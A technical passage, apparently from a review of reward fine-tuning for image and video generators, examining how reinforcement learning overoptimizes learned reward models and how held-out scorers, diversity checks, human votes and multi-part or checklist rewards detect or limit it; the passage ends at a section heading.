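*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; later presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026) divides an image generator's HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the base model's scores and averages the three ratios, so the base model's composite score is 1. The table shows the paper's results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after ordinary Flow-GRPO training on each of three rewards.

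| Training reward | Change in training reward | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Text rendering | 0.58 to 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 21.5 to 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

The composite detected the damage from the first two rewards, which check objects and lettering and don't reward visual appeal, but it missed the damage from PickScore. Wang and colleagues report that the generator trained on PickScore produced nearly identical faces from different starting noise and people with distorted bodies, yet its composite score was 16% higher than the base model's. All three held-out scorers rate broad preference or quality, as PickScore does, and HPSv2 was trained from the same starting network as PickScore.

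The composite also depends on each scorer's zero point, which is arbitrary for a preference score. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would lower the last composite in the table from 1.16 to 1.11. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting each reward model's scores so that the original model averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to unit variance. An image composite could do the same by subtracting the average score of the base model's images from each score and dividing by the spread of the base model's scores.

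### Why checklist benchmarks favour checklist rewards

A checklist benchmark and a checklist reward overlap in several ways. Both mostly test whether the image contains what the prompt named, so training on the reward also trains the generator for the benchmark. Both ignore whatever their questions leave out, so worse lighting or anatomy may lower neither score. If the same vision-language model answers both sets of questions, any trick that gets a false yes in training will also get one on the benchmark.

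Suppose 70 of a base model's 100 fox pictures show the fox asleep. After training on a checklist, 75 do, and another 15 have blurred faces that the judge wrongly marks as asleep. A benchmark that uses the same judge and a similar question would show an improvement from 70 to 90, when the real improvement is from 70 to 75. Training on a preference score doesn't particularly encourage the blur, so the benchmark wouldn't inflate that generator's result in the same way.

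Something similar happens with object detectors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out that the official GenEval code and the version used as a training reward share a detector and a colour classifier, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence. It compared single images from an RL-trained FLUX.1-dev with images that a vision-language model had picked from several drawn by the untrained generator. A detector-based judge rated the picked images correct 9.2 percentage points less often than the trained generator's, while a vision-language judge rated them correct 0.3 points more often. Each judge gave higher scores to the images that a system of its own kind had helped to produce. Human checks on another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, showed that the vision-language judge accepted many of the picker's mistakes.

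A held-out reward should therefore not share training data, a judge model or a question format with the training reward. Comparing a checklist with a preference score probably requires more than one test. A developer can score the checklist-trained generator with an unrelated preference scorer, score the preference-trained generator with an unrelated checklist, and have a third judge compare their images directly. A generator's gain on the type of test it wasn't trained on counts for more than a gain on the type it was trained on. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) crosses out held-out scores in its results table when a generator was trained on closely related rewards.

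*Arena-T2I Hard*, which introduces both a checklist benchmark and a checklist reward, makes the comparison fairer by using a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge the trained generators. For each of 1,000 prompts, the judge chooses between two images. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, to guard against a preference for whichever image comes first. But the judge's instructions cover faithfulness, text-image alignment, text rendering and overall image quality. Most of these concern content, so the test still favors a reward that checks content.

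### Peak and fall

After choosing the held-out rewards, the developer saves checkpoints throughout both runs and plots the training and held-out rewards for each. The following numbers are invented. Rewards A and B each trained a copy of the same generator, and each score is the difference from the base model's average.

| KL from base model | A: training reward | A: held-out reward | B: training reward | B: held-out reward |
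|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 3.4 | −0.20 | 2.4 | 0.40 |

Reward A peaks at 0.50 and then falls by 0.70, ending below the base model. Reward B peaks at 0.45 and falls by 0.05. If the developer reports only the best checkpoint of each run, A scores higher, and the comparison leaves out A's much larger decline after its peak.

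A developer who has a trustworthy held-out reward and can stop at a divergence of 10 gets a slightly better generator from A, but by 20 A is already behind B. Reward B leaves much more room for error in when to stop, so it would suit someone who plans to keep training or can't check the images often. A test of resistance to overoptimization should report the peak, the divergence at which it occurs, and the fall by some stated later divergence, since neither of these runs would have shown a fall if both had ended at 10.

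Best-checkpoint reporting is common. Ban and colleagues' main table gives win rates against the base model on 1,000 prompts, and each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints between steps 30 and 150. They used a Gemini judge to choose the checkpoint and also report results from a second judge, GPT-5.4. This is a reasonable way to find a generator worth releasing, but it can't show how quickly training overoptimizes a reward.

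Picking the best checkpoint also inflates its score a little. A win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.8 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the checkpoints share prompts and their errors tend to be correlated. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another, preferably with a different judge, removes most of the bias.

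A falling held-out score needs interpretation. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) trained generators on GenEval and saw PickScore drop slightly late in training while CLIP's text-matching score rose. It concludes that reward hacking didn't cause the GenEval gain, and attributes the drop to GenEval rewarding simple, unambiguous images that its detector can easily recognize. Someone who wants attractive pictures might still call that overoptimization. CLIP's score couldn't show whether the pictures became less attractive, because it measures how well an image matches its prompt, not how good it looks. The developer should decide before training which losses in quality will count as damage.

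### Diversity and human votes

A scorer that rates one image at a time can't detect that a generator has started producing the same picture repeatedly. In *Distribution-Based Regularization*, a held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 training steps, while a measure of the differences between images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. The paper therefore doesn't use held-out rewards to measure reward hacking. At each checkpoint, the developer should generate several images for every test prompt and measure how much they differ.

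People should then compare the generators directly, without knowing which reward produced which image. The voting page should randomize which image appears on the left, and it should use prompts that neither run trained on. The comparison should include checkpoints from after the peak as well as the best ones, since the held-out rewards may not show accurately where the damage began. Asking separately about looks and prompt-following also helps. Wang and colleagues asked about image quality, text alignment and overall quality, using 100 pairs of images for each of two training tasks.

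The number of votes can give a false impression of precision. If ten people compare the same two images, their votes partly repeat one another, because an image with an obvious extra arm will lose most of them. Let each vote have variance $s^2$, and let any two votes on the same prompt have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $m$ such votes is

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

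For independent votes it would be $s^2/m$. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the total number of votes by this factor gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information.

Suppose ten people vote on each of 100 prompts, and $\rho$ is 0.3. If the two generators are about evenly matched overall, this means two voters agree on a pair 65% of the time. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 1,000 votes give about as much information as 270 independent ones. If generator B wins 55% of the votes, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 58%, which excludes 50%. The corrected interval is about 49% to 61%, which includes 50%, so the generators may be equally good.

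More prompts help much more than more votes per prompt.

| Prompts | Votes per prompt | Total votes | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 769 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of voters would provide no more information than 333 independent votes. Votes from the same person can also be correlated, for instance if one voter always picks the brighter image, so it's better to spread the votes over many people. A few prompts with repeated votes are still needed to estimate $\rho$.

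### Several training runs

All these votes are on images from one training run per reward. A second run with a different random seed samples different images, which get different advantages and may lead to a different exploit. Adding voters doesn't measure this variation, so the developer has to repeat the training with different seeds.

Kang and colleagues' results show how much scores can vary between seeds. In one experiment, they limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic score, and trained with three seeds. Two variants of an earlier method, SEIKO, ended with average held-out ImageReward scores of −1.69 and −1.08, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.64 and 0.96. The gap of 0.61 between them is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67, so a single run of each could easily have put them in the opposite order. The two variants of Kang and colleagues' own method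 scored 1.14 and 1.10, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.12, so its lead over SEIKO is much larger than the variation between seeds.

Averaging the curves from several seeds can hide a collapse. If one run in three collapses and the others stay level, the average shows a mild decline that none of the runs had. The developer should plot every run separately and calculate each run's peak and fall before averaging them.

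## Combining separately scored qualities

An image generator trained on separate scores for looks and content should have fewer ways to raise its reward without making better images, because a fault that doesn't affect one score may lower the other. Experiments only partly support this. Both scorers can miss the same fault, and when the scores are added together, a high score for one quality can still offset a low score for the other.

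### A preference score plus an object detector

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, as a language model generates text, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. Three rewards used a single scorer: HPS for preference, Grounding DINO (GDino) for objects, or ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to assess whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS and GDino. The team tracked eight metrics during training. HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic score and DeQA, an image-quality model, mainly measure how an image looks. GDino, ORM and VQAScore measure how well it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both.

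Training on each scorer alone raised similar metrics and lowered others. With GDino or ORM, the training reward rose steadily while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, none of which served as a training reward, did not rise consistently in any run.

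The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains than either scorer alone. But the resulting images were still oversaturated, and Hong and colleagues observe that training remained biased toward gains in HPS. One possible reason is that GDino often gives different images the same score. In a separate test, it did so for 143 of 202 pairs. When all the images in a group get the same GDino score, only their HPS scores affect which ones the optimizer reinforces.

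### Malformed objects

Hong and colleagues tested whether existing scorers could detect the malformed objects that appeared under all four rewards. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as containing artifacts, and counted how often each scorer rated the clean image higher. Ties counted as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
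|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, a scorer guessing at random would get between 43% and 57% right about 95% of the time. The results for HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than guessing, and the aesthetic score slightly favored the flawed images. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the flawed image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227.

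GDino, ORM and UnifiedReward rarely picked the wrong image, but they often gave both the same score. UnifiedReward was right in 86 of the 110 pairs it scored differently, or 78%, close to ArtifactReward's 81%, so its main weakness is that its scores are too coarse. On malformed objects, GDino mostly gives ties and HPS is right about as often as chance, which explains why combining them didn't remove these objects. ImageReward, a scalar preference score, did slightly better than UnifiedReward, so a scorer doesn't need separate parts to detect artifacts.

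Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill this gap, using about 200 labelled images. It is a prompt for an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They started with a plain question about whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. In each round, an automatic procedure collected images that the model misjudged with the current prompt, analysed the errors in words, and wrote new versions of the prompt. It then scored each version by the probability that the model gave to the correct labels, and kept the best few for the next round. One finished prompt covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic effects.

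The reward comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75. Using the probabilities rather than the answer alone gives a nearly certain "no" a different reward from a doubtful one, which is why ArtifactReward tied only twice. Its accuracy of 0.80 would be somewhat inflated if any of the 200 images used to tune the prompt were also in the test pairs.

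### What the artifact penalty gained and cost

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The results below are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

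| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | WISE total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |

Adding GDino to HPS gave almost the same total as adding ArtifactReward, but GDino mostly helped consistency, while ArtifactReward mostly helped realism. Using all three gave the highest total of these five, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.596 to 0.521 when ArtifactReward was added to HPS and GDino.

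This loss barely affects the WISE total, because aesthetic quality makes up only a tenth of it. If aesthetic quality counted for 60% and the other two marks for 20% each, adding ArtifactReward would lower the total from 0.517 to 0.495. But the generator trained on HPS alone had the highest aesthetic mark in the table, and its images were oversaturated. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower mark to less exaggerated colour, which many people would consider an improvement.

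The 7-billion-parameter version benefited less. Its WISE total was 0.469 before training and fell to 0.451 after training on HPS alone. Training on HPS and GDino together raised it to 0.516, and adding ArtifactReward raised it by only another 0.006. On a second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned language models to judge perception and prompt-matching, adding ArtifactReward left the total at about 1.015.

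All these ratings come from automated judges assessing finished generators, and people might not agree with them. A longer run might find ways to exploit ArtifactReward too, since it was wrong on about a fifth of the test pairs and an optimizer could exploit such errors.

### Fixed questions with learned weights

A reward can have many more than three parts. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about an image, 61 in all. The questions are the same for every prompt, unlike those in a checklist written for each prompt. They cover five dimensions: alignment with the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers,

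$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

Xu and colleagues fit the weights by logistic regression on about 44,000 human choices between two images, so that the difference between the images' rewards predicts which one people chose. Suppose image A passes a question with a weight of 0.8 that image B fails, and B passes one with a weight of 0.3 that A fails. A's reward is 0.5 higher, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.62. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of answers as the score. Human choices still determine how much looks count relative to content, but a developer can read and change the weights.

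Some of the questions could reward familiar exploits. One is whether the colours are bright, another is whether the image is very rich, and only one item on the list concerns the prompt. The fitting procedure also sets negative weights to zero, so answering yes to a question cannot lower the reward. If the brightness and richness questions have large weights, a generator could raise its reward by making the same vivid, crowded pictures that it learns to make under HPS.

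Xu and colleagues' main contribution to preventing overoptimization is how they use the scores to select training pairs. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of image pairs and makes the better image in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. To stop a gain in one dimension from hiding a loss in another, they kept only pairs in which one image scored at least as high as the other on every dimension.

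They tested this stricter rule by training the video generator CogVideoX-5B for 300 steps on about 5,000 pairs, chosen either by the rule or by total reward. VisionReward itself gave the scores below. "Preservation" is one of its video dimensions.

| Training pairs | Alignment | Quality | Movement | Physics | Preservation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
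| Better on total reward | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| At least as good on every dimension | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

When Xu and colleagues chose pairs by total reward, the total rose while alignment and movement fell. In 28% of those pairs, the winner was worse on at least one dimension. VisionReward's separate scores were enough to detect this trade-off, but adding them up hid it. The stricter rule removed the loss in alignment and reduced the loss in movement.

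An even stricter rule, which required the winner to do at least as well on every question, didn't help. The total was 4.514, about the same as with pairs chosen by total reward. Comparing dimensions seems to have worked better than comparing individual answers.

Xu and colleagues also compared VisionReward with HPSv2 on images, under unusually well-matched conditions. They trained the same generator, SDXL, with the same settings on about 760,000 pairs chosen by VisionReward or 770,000 chosen by HPSv2. On the held-out PickScore, the original model averaged 22.25, the HPSv2 version 22.58 and the VisionReward version 22.61. Their aesthetic scores, in the same order, were 5.463, 5.599 and 5.612. People preferred the VisionReward version to the HPSv2 version, although the two had nearly equal held-out scores.

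None of this tests long optimization. The generator produced all the images in the pairs before training, so the trained generator never received a reward for a new kind of image. DPO on a fixed set gives it much less opportunity to exploit the reward than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would.

Scoring several dimensions separately also doesn't guarantee a good reward. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller video generator, CogVideoX-2B, on VideoScore, another reward with separate dimensions. On their own benchmark, the model's stability score fell from 0.272 to 0.242 and its preservation score from 0.584 to 0.557. Training on VisionReward raised both scores.

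### Detailed labels and accuracy

VisionReward needed about three million human answers to questions about images. It is uncertain whether labels this detailed give a better scorer than simple ratings. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on about 5,000 images, with nine people rating their satisfaction with each one. One scorer learned to predict the average rating directly. The other first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or its objects matched the prompt, and combined them linearly into a rating.

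The direct scorer predicted held-out ratings better than the attribute scorer, but this advantage didn't carry over to selecting images. Collins and colleagues used both scorers to select images from a generator's output and asked people to compare the selections. People chose the direct scorer's image 25.6% of the time and the attribute scorer's 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5%.

Attributes did help in a second experiment, in which Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rating that depended on exactly three attributes: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A scorer that learned these three attributes beat the direct scorer. Adding the other image attributes helped little more, and a scorer that learned only those others did far worse.

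Like a checklist, the attribute scorer can't measure anything its attributes leave out. A developer who splits a reward into dimensions has to choose the right ones, and can't tell from people's votes which those are.

The study is limited as evidence about image rewards. A model, PaLI, supplied the attribute labels, so poor labels may explain some of the first result. Collins and colleagues also didn't train a generator. Xu and colleagues used human labels, and their model, VisionReward, got results closer to those of single scores. It predicted 81.7% of the choices in HPSv2's test data, against 83.3% for HPSv2 itself. On a new set of 500 image pairs, it predicted 59.5% of the non-tied choices, against 57.6% for PickScore.

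### When more scorers make things worse

Adding a scorer to a reward could do more harm than good if it is easier to exploit than the others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* with four scorers: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. The team had introduced the last two in 2025. ICT doesn't penalize extra detail, and HP looks only at the image. The scorers conflict. When the team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

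Ba and colleagues give two reasons why training on several rewards leads to hacking. The first is that prompts have different ceilings: a good image of a plain white cup may never score as high as a good image of a mountain sunset. Common methods ignore this and minimize a loss of the form

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. According to the paper, when $C$ lies above what good images for a prompt can reach, the optimizer pushes the generator past them into images that exploit the scorers.

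The role of $C$ in this argument is doubtful, because the gradient of a constant is zero and changing $C$ has no effect on training. The problem with this loss seems instead to be that it has no stopping point, like a preference score on its own.

Ba and colleagues' remedy gives training a stopping point. Before training, they draw 50 images for each prompt and keep those on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image does at least as well on every scorer and better on at least one. Among images with scores of (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6), the first two are on the frontier, and the third isn't because the second beats it on both scores. Training then moves new images toward the frontier's scores. Each new image is matched to a target using optimal transport, which here minimizes the total squared distance between the images' scores and their targets' scores.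 Because the distance is squared, the pull weakens as an image approaches its target.

The second reason is that weak scorers are easier to exploit. Ba and colleagues measured how often each scorer agreed with preference labels and found 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS, and 88% for both ICT and HP. The comparison favours ICT and HP, because half of the test data came from a dataset the team built in the same 2025 paper. During training, GPT-4o checked sample images every 100 steps for signs of a breakdown. It attributed oversaturation and vertical stripes at step 200 to HPS, and pixelated textures at step 600 to CLIP. Each time, the procedure dropped the scorer and returned to an earlier checkpoint. After step 800, training continued with ICT and HP alone, using the generator's best images as new targets.

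Ba and colleagues counted how often a trained generator's image beat the base model's on several scorers at once. This is stricter than comparing averages, which can rise because of one inflated score.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of four, 2:3:2:3 | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Ceiling for each prompt, weighted sum | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
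| Ceiling for each prompt and scorer | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

HP alone did as well as the weighted sum on all four scorers, and better on the pair that includes HP. Adding the other three scorers reduced the share of images that got worse on everything from 4.1% to 2.6%. The sum therefore gave some protection against complete failures but produced no more all-round improvements than HP alone.

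The table gives little support to the ceiling explanation. Two of the methods gave each prompt its own ceiling without optimal transport, and neither clearly beat the ordinary weighted sum. The weak-scorer explanation has more support. Adding GPT-4o's checks to training on the precomputed frontiers raised the share of images that improved on all four scorers from 7.4% to 14.9%, and cut the share that got worse on all four from 7.2% to 4.3%.

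Even so, the checks may have identified the wrong scorer as the source of the hacking. On one prompt, experts saw HPS-induced hacking from step 200, but Ba and colleagues report that the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224 between steps 100 and 500, while ICT rose from 0.784 to 0.866. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen. ICT and HP can also fail, since the reference images that GPT-4o used included a loss of depth from ICT and edge artifacts from HP.

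Annotators also preferred the full method to the base model 76% of the time, to the weighted sum 80% and to HP alone 61%. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests 93 judgments per opponent and a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The lead over HP alone is therefore only just outside the margin of error. The full method beat the weighted sum at least as often as it beat the base model, which suggests that adding four scorers together had gained little that people could see.

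### A multi-part reward that voters rejected

The clearest failure under human rating comes from video. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 using VideoAlign as the reward. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes VideoAlign as a multidimensional reward model. Two training runs used Flow-GRPO with different strengths of KL penalty, and a third used DanceGRPO, a related method. After 256 iterations, all three runs had a higher reward than the base model. But in blind comparisons, people preferred the trained generators' videos only 4% to 8% of the time and the base model's 32% to 84% of the time. The rest were ties.

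Some of the videos were over-coloured and static, others blurry, and many ignored parts of the prompt. Ye and colleagues found that the older methods gained reward by raising some scores at the expense of others, as the generator trained on VisionReward's totals had done. Another video project, *ContentV* (2025), reports that a reward based on a vision-language model put too much weight on literal prompt-following and led to worse videos, so the developers chose a CLIP-based scorer for visual quality instead.

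The same VideoAlign reward gave a better result with a different safeguard. Ye and colleagues' own method, DDRL, continues ordinary diffusion training on real or synthetic videos alongside the reward updates, which keeps the generator close to realistic footage. In comparisons with the base model, people preferred DDRL's videos 32% of the time, preferred the base model's 16% of the time, and called the other 52% ties.

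The older methods didn't fail in every comparison. In another set of votes on text-to-video generation with the 2-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues compared each generator with DDRL. The base model lost by 22.9 percentage points and DanceGRPO by 10.5, which suggests DanceGRPO was better than the base model. When the generator started from an image as well as a text, DanceGRPO lost by 6.4 points and the base model by 4.2. Ye and colleagues mention early stopping for some of the older methods' runs, so the two sets of votes may reflect different amounts of training on the same reward.

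## Checklists and learned rubrics

A checklist divides the reward into ten or twenty narrow questions, more finely than a handful of quality scores does. Two papers compare generators trained on such lists with generators trained on single preference scores. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ten new questions for every prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* learns one list of about twenty rules from people's choices and uses it for all prompts. Both papers report higher benchmark scores with the checklist, but neither uses a held-out reward to track image quality over a long training run.

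### Ten questions for each prompt

Before training, Feng and colleagues ask o4-mini, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to list up to ten things a user would check in an image made from a given prompt. They repeat the request several times and shuffle the suggested topics so that their order doesn't decide which ones get used. They pool the answers, discard malformed ones, and have o4-mini choose the ten most important. For a prompt about a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater, the criteria include exactly one white cat, solid white fur, a navy-and-white sweater, and a background that suits a soccer game.

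During training, o4-mini receives the image, the prompt and one criterion at a time, and returns 1 if the image meets the criterion or 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of criteria met,

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the answer for criterion $i$. The reward therefore has only eleven possible values, and every criterion counts equally. An image without the cat fails both the criterion about the number of cats and the one about white fur, so it loses 0.2, while an unsuitable background costs 0.1.

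Feng and colleagues tested other list lengths on an autoregressive generator built on the language model Phi-3. Its GenEval score was 0.787 after training with four criteria, 0.833 with eight, 0.847 with ten and 0.843 with twelve. It scored 0.804 after training on HPSv2, a single preference score, so the four-criterion checklist did worse than HPSv2. Replacing the yes-or-no answers with finer-grained scores lowered the ten-criterion result to 0.817.

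### RubricRL against single scores

Feng and colleagues also trained two diffusion generators, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, with DiffusionNFT. They kept the framework and settings the same and changed only the reward. Besides single scorers, they tried fixed-weight combinations of several scorers, including one from the earlier X-Omni project. They tested the trained generators on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts.

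| Training reward | Qwen-Image, GenEval | Qwen-Image, DPG-Bench | FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | FLUX.1-dev, DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.841 | 82.4 | 0.812 | 64.0 |
| CLIP text matching | 0.852 | 85.1 | 0.852 | 65.8 |
| HPSv2 | 0.794 | 85.3 | 0.802 | 66.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.817 | 86.0 | 0.828 | 66.4 |
| X-Omni combination | 0.854 | 85.8 | 0.833 | 65.2 |
| Ten-question checklist | 0.909 | 86.2 | 0.897 | 67.7 |

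HPSv2's effect on how well Qwen-Image followed prompts depended on the benchmark. On GenEval, HPSv2 made the generator worse, while the checklist made it much better. The largest loss under HPSv2 was in object placement, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.655. With the checklist, that score rose to 0.828. On DPG-Bench, HPSv2 improved the generator by almost three points, to a score only one point below the checklist's.

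The instructions for choosing the ten criteria may explain the difference. They name GenEval and reserve six or seven of the criteria for the kinds of content it tests, such as objects, colours, positions and counts. The other three or four, under a heading that names DPG-Bench, are for realism, scene consistency and similar qualities. The training reward therefore measures nearly the same things as GenEval. The GenEval gains are probably real, since the benchmark relies on an object detector rather than o4-mini, but they mainly show that a generator improves at what its reward measures.

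The CLIP result supports this reading. CLIP's text-matching score is a single number, yet it closes about half the GenEval gap between HPSv2 and the checklist on both generators. That half seems to come from rewarding content instead of general appeal, and it can't come from splitting the reward into questions. The X-Omni combination has several parts, but it did about as well as CLIP alone on Qwen-Image and worse on FLUX.1-dev.

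HPSv2 raised GenEval scores for some generators instead of lowering them. The Phi-3 generator improved from 0.762 to 0.804, and a smaller one built on Qwen2.5 from 0.524 to 0.556, although the checklist raised both further. Both started with lower GenEval scores, so there may have been more room for improvement from a reward that mostly improves general quality.

Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison between rewards. For the Qwen2.5 generator trained with LLaVA-Reward-Phi, one of the single scorers, every category score reported on both benchmarks is the same as before training. Either that run had no effect or the table repeats the base model's scores by mistake.

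To check whether improving the content made the images look worse, Feng and colleagues scored them with an aesthetic predictor not used in training. Qwen-Image's score rose from 5.33 to 5.68 with the checklist and to 5.78 with HPSv2. The Phi-3 generator's score rose from 4.96 to 5.36 with the checklist and to 5.29 with HPSv2. These gains are only weak evidence against an obvious loss of appeal, because the HPSv2 run in *Pref-GRPO* also raised an aesthetic score while its images became oversaturated.

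### The model that answers the questions

The checklist's lead depends on which model does the grading. Feng and colleagues repeated the Phi-3 training using open Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters as graders.

| Training reward for the Phi-3 generator | GenEval |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.762 |
| Checklist, 3B grader | 0.791 |
| Checklist, 7B grader | 0.796 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.800 |
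| HPSv2 | 0.804 |
| CLIP text matching | 0.809 |
| Checklist, 32B grader | 0.812 |
| Checklist, o4-mini | 0.847 |

With the 3B and 7B graders, the checklist did no better than any of the three single scores, and with the 32B grader it did only slightly better. A fair comparison needs a checklist and a single score from the same network, and the 7B row comes close to that. According to *AutoRubric-T2I*, UnifiedReward is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If Feng and colleagues used that version, the checklist's 0.796 and UnifiedReward's 0.800 suggest that the questions gave no advantage at this size. The networks still differ, because UnifiedReward had additional training on preferences and the 7B grader did not.

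Ten people checked o4-mini's work on 1,000 criteria written for 100 prompts. They found that 98.1% of the criteria fit the prompt and 0.95% added a requirement the prompt didn't contain. They agreed with 94.8% of o4-mini's yes-or-no answers. At that rate, o4-mini gives about one wrong answer for every two images, and each wrong answer changes the reward by 0.1. The average doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one kind of question.

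Counting is one area where o4-mini's errors cluster. It miscounts overlapping zebras, tangled bicycles and poles near traffic lights, especially in poorly drawn images. Feng and colleagues use this to explain why the small Qwen2.5 generator didn't learn to count. Its GenEval counting score was 0.250 before training and 0.247 after, while the stronger Phi-3 generator's score rose from 0.456 to 0.613.

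Their other results show that miscounting is an incomplete explanation. Using the checklist only to select the best four of eight images from the untrained Qwen2.5 generator raised the counting score to 0.375. The grader could therefore distinguish better counts from worse ones even among weak images, but training on its answers brought no improvement. Perhaps the optimizer found images that o4-mini miscounts, or what the generator learned from the training prompts didn't carry over to GenEval's.

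Feng and colleagues also blame miscounting for a drop on DPG-Bench's "other" category, where the same generator's score fell from 84.3 to 68.0. But training on CLIP lowered the score to 67.6 and training on HPSv2 lowered it to 68.8. Neither reward involves o4-mini, so something common to the training runs must account for most of the loss.

The better grader costs more. Each prompt in the Phi-3 training needs 160 answers, ten for each of 16 images. A pass through the 11,000 training captions costs about $1,180 in o4-mini fees.

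### Learning the rules from choices

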